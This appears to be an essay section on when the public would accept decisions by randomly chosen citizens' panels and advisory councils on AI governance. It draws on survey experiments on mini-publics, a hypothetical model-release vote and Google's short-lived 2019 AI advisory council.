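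Outsiders can also keep some control over a body chosen by lot. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont on the blog Equality by Lot, recommends pairing such a body with an elected chamber, so that the public can scrutinise each bill before it becomes law. Similarly, a regulator could be required to confirm an AI panel's decisions, but this would give outsiders some control by taking away some of the panel's power.

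In *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren propose two uses for mini-publics that don't require binding power. The first is for citizens, who don't have time to study every public question. They could treat a mini-public as a "trusted information proxy" and consult its conclusions before making up their own minds, which Warren and Gastil call a division of cognitive labour. A mini-public's members have heard both sides and have no party or career to protect, which may make them more trustworthy than a politician or a lobbyist. The second is for policymakers facing new issues, including many decisions about AI. A mini-public can show them what people are likely to care about before most people have formed an opinion.

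In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) cites evidence that reading these statements improves people's factual knowledge and can counteract their tendency to reason towards the conclusion they already favour. These effects depended little on how legitimate readers thought the panel was, so such a panel may be a useful source of information even for people who would never accept its authority to make decisions.

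### An informed panel against current opinion

In the release example, the public would prefer release to vetted users (B) over general release (A) by 55 to 45 once it had learned about the model. Suppose it hasn't yet, and 60 per cent currently prefer A. A panel of 100 that exactly mirrors the public starts at 60 to 40 for A. After five days studying the safety evaluations, it votes 55 to 45 for B.

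The panel passes the outcome-match test, but most people outside it currently want the opposite decision, and Lafont would ask why they should accept the panel's.

The panel cannot assure A's supporters that they would have changed their minds too. If nobody switched from B to A, 15 of the 60 members who originally preferred A changed their minds and 45 did not. If outsiders who prefer A reacted as these members did, only a quarter of them would come to agree with the panel. The rest would still disagree after hearing everything the members heard, and unlike people who lose an ordinary vote, they would have had no vote in the decision.

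Outsiders also have a statistical reason to doubt a panel's decision. When the public is split 55 to 45, a random panel of about 100 sides with the minority roughly 16 per cent of the time. A lopsided panel vote would be much harder to dismiss.

Landemore's reply works in this case if the public approved the panel's powers beforehand. Losing one decision is then part of an arrangement that people accepted, as long as they can still change the arrangement. Her reply does not work if the company set up the panel by itself, because a company cannot authorise a panel on the public's behalf, however it picks the members.

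MacKenzie and Warren would have the panel publish its conclusion and leave the decision to someone else. Ideally, enough of the public would then change their minds to remove the conflict. Just over one in six of A's supporters would have to switch to bring its support below half. One in four of A's supporters on the panel switched, but they had five days to consider the question. If people who only read a summary are half as likely to switch, support for A falls from 60 per cent to 52.5. The regulator would still have to choose between an informed panel and an uninformed majority.

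A panel could make its advice more useful by publishing how members voted before and after the discussion. Someone who favours general release could then look up what persuaded the 15 members and why the 45 were not convinced. This is much harder if the decisive evidence describes how to get around the model's safeguards, because outsiders have to trust the panel on the facts as well as the values.

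How serious Lafont's objection is also depends on who would make the decision if there were no panel. A panel that replaces a referendum takes power away from every voter, but if a company's chief executive would otherwise have decided, the public loses no power because it had none. Such a panel may still lack a democratic mandate, as the executive did.

### How people react when a decision goes against them

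Acceptance of a decision is easiest to study among people who dislike it, since others usually have no reason to complain. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each respondent then read about an imaginary decision on the proposal that went against their own view.

The researchers randomly varied two parts of the story. Either parliament or voters in a referendum made the final decision. There was also either no citizens' assembly, an assembly that recommended what the respondent wanted and was overruled, or an assembly that recommended the opposite and was followed. Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 10, implied by the study's regression results.

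| Final decision | Citizens' assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Averaged over both kinds of final decision, an assembly that got its way raised fairness ratings by almost one point and acceptance ratings by about 0.6. An assembly that was overruled raised fairness ratings by about half a point and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less if voters overruled the assembly than if politicians did, but found no clear difference.

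A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2. People who lose seem to care more about having had a vote than about whether a group of fellow citizens studied the question. This partly supports Lafont's view as a description of what people want, although a survey cannot establish what they are entitled to.

The benefits of an assembly appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians. Companies may hope for the same effect among people who distrust the AI industry, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include an assembly with the final say, and it is easier to say on a survey that you would accept an imaginary basic income law than to live with a real one.

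Governments often overrule real assemblies. According to Germann and colleagues, the French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations of its Citizens' Convention for Climate and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 per cent. In a British Columbia referendum, voters rejected an assembly's plan for a new electoral system. Overruling an assembly did no measurable harm in the Irish experiment, but van Dijk and Lefevere found in Belgium that ignoring a mini-public's recommendation can make a process seem less legitimate than it would have seemed without a mini-public.

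People also seem reluctant to let mini-publics make binding decisions. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between two imaginary mini-publics in each of five pairs. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. Replacing some of the citizens with politicians raised a mini-public's chances of being chosen by 5.7 points. The results were nearly identical in all three countries. Respondents who distrusted politicians but trusted ordinary citizens were more open to binding powers, but even they did not really favour them.

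In the same experiment, respondents preferred larger groups to smaller ones and clear majorities to narrow ones. Both preferences make statistical sense, but respondents gave up nothing by choosing the larger of two hypothetical panels, so the result does not show that people would reject a good small one.

### Members who seem like oneself

Many people will never read about a panel's procedures, but they may notice whether any of its members resemble them. According to Himmelroos and colleagues, *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (Pow, van Dijk and Marien, 2020) found in survey data from Northern Ireland that people who felt a mini-public included "people like me" trusted it more and found its decisions more acceptable. Such a survey cannot show whether feeling represented came first, because people who already like the idea of a mini-public may find it easier to identify with its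 members.

Cutler and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes were especially likely to trust British Columbia's assembly if they saw people like themselves on it. People without such attitudes were more willing to follow its advice if they believed its members had become experts on the subject. A panel may therefore have to look both ordinary and knowledgeable, but training that impresses the second group could make members seem less ordinary to the first.

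Telling people that organisers chose a panel's members by lot does little to make its decision seem more legitimate. *The right kind of participation?* (Jacobs and Kaufmann, 2021) found that people consider a decision more legitimate if it involves a mini-public than if citizens have no part in it, but no more legitimate than if anyone can take part. Pow's experiment in Northern Ireland, reported in *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, also found no overall effect of how organisers select members, although individuals differed in their reactions. Goldberg and colleagues' respondents did prefer random selection to volunteers, perhaps because they saw the two side by side.

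This is awkward for organisers, because a company that cares only about whether outsiders accept a decision could skip the lottery to save money and end up with worse decisions as a result.

People do react when they learn that a panel is skewed against them. In another Irish experiment on basic income, 1,308 people read about an assembly whose make-up varied, and then about a decision they disliked. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with parliament deciding alone. This gain fell by about half when people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and disappeared when they were over-represented by 20.

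A gap of 20 points is quite possible, since the panel drawn from mostly worried volunteers was off by 25. Real mini-publics often have too many highly educated members, but the public seldom hears about it. People may therefore accept mini-publics partly because nobody looks closely at who took part, and an AI company's opponents would have a strong incentive to check.

Visible traits can also affect how people judge a decision. In *All Male Panels?* (2019), Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo showed Americans news reports about a committee of state legislators that was either all male or half women. Respondents considered the process more legitimate when the committee was balanced, whichever way it decided. Balance also made a decision that went against women's interests seem more legitimate. Respondents were reacting to the membership alone, although women may well improve a real committee's deliberations.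 A company could exploit this by appointing a diverse panel to defend a decision it has already made.

### Experts, juries and agreeable results

The closest evidence on oversight of technology companies comes from content moderation. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) presented American Facebook users with decisions about posts, attributing each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Respondents found the expert panels more legitimate than the juries or the algorithm, although earlier research had suggested that juries would do best because they are independent and democratic.

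This fits the survey in which Americans trusted independent experts to handle AI guardrails, and it suggests that a small technical panel could be accepted without resembling the public. But deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules is closer to applying a norm than to choosing one. People who want an expert to classify posts may not want one to decide how much danger they should live with.

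In Pan and colleagues' experiment, whether respondents agreed with a decision mattered even more than who had made it. Goldberg and colleagues also found more support for mini-publics whose conclusions matched the respondent's own view. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people who like a decision accept it, but only 40 per cent of those who dislike it do. If the public is split 55 to 45 in favour, 67.5 per cent would accept the decision. A fairer process that raised acceptance among those who dislike it to 50 per cent would bring the total to 72 per cent. An option that 80 per cent of people like would reach 80 per cent acceptance without any improvement in the process.

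High approval is weak evidence that people accept a panel's authority, because they may just have liked its decisions so far. A better test is to ask people who lost on a decision that matters to them whether they still accept the panel's authority, and to compare their answers with those of people who lost under a different process.

### Google's council of 2019

Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year on difficult questions such as facial recognition. It closed the council nine days later, before the advisers had met or made any decisions.

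Most of the anger was about Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, less than a year after employees had protested against Google's work on military drones. Another of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve.

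People protested against the council even though Google had every right to pick its own advisers and the council had no power over anyone. The council could have applied the AI principles Google had published the year before, but the protesters evidently thought the interpretation would depend on which eight qualified people Google chose.

Replacing James might not have saved the council either. Google wanted a range of opinions, and many conservatives would have seen her removal as proof that theirs did not count. On a council of only eight people, every appointment looks like an endorsement. A random panel of 100 Americans would include many people who agree with James and many who signed petitions like the one against her, but nobody could accuse the company of endorsing any of them.

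A company that prefers to appoint its panel could at least publish its criteria and a list of nominees, then invite objections before confirming anyone. With that process, Google would probably have learned about the opposition to James while it could still explain or change its choice. Once employees were collecting signatures, changing the choice would have looked like giving in to them, and explaining it would have looked like ignoring them.

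### What accountability can add

Publishing a panel's reasons is the most obvious way to help outsiders defer to it less blindly. Himmelroos and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons, using a real citizens' jury. In 2021, 33 Finns met online for three days to comment on the government's proposed climate measures. The researchers described the jury to 2,992 people and randomly varied whether the description mentioned the university researchers who organised it, how they chose the members, the members' questions to experts, and one of the jury's recommendations with the reasons for it.

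Only the recommendation raised overall trust, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Information about the selection did make people somewhat more likely to believe that the jury could represent diverse viewpoints and influence policy. The four pieces of information together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in respondents' trust.

The reasons may not have caused even this small effect. Respondents saw either both the proposal and the reasons or neither, so they may have just liked the proposal, which was to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising other prices. Few shoppers would oppose that. Published reasons are still useful because critics can use them to find mistakes, but a company should not expect them to persuade people who dislike the result.

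An appeal gives people who disagree with a decision an alternative to protest, but its usefulness depends on what they can appeal about. If they can demand a new panel of the same size whenever they lose, the second decision replaces the first but is no more likely to match the public's view. Appeals are more useful for checking specific faults, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, evidence that the panel ignored or a decision outside its mandate. Neither the panel nor the company should appoint the body that hears appeals.

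Under term limits, the members who outvote someone this year will eventually leave the panel. On a panel of 12 with three-year terms, four members could leave each year while eight who remember earlier cases stay. If nobody can serve twice, members have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them. The drawback is a loss of experience, which is greater on a technical panel than on one that states values. Term limits also do not correct a biased selection process, which will replace each departing member with someone similar.

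The most important rule for an advisory panel may be that the company or government must answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, saying what it will do and why. Meta already has to respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations. Written answers let the public hold the company or government to what it said, and make it harder to quietly drop the inconvenient recommendations.

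It is less clear that an explanation makes losers more willing to accept being overruled. Germann and colleagues varied whether an assembly's recommendation was followed, but not whether those who overruled it gave good reasons. If reasons make no difference, a company that regularly rejects its panel's advice will gain little acceptance by asking for it, even if the company explains each rejection.
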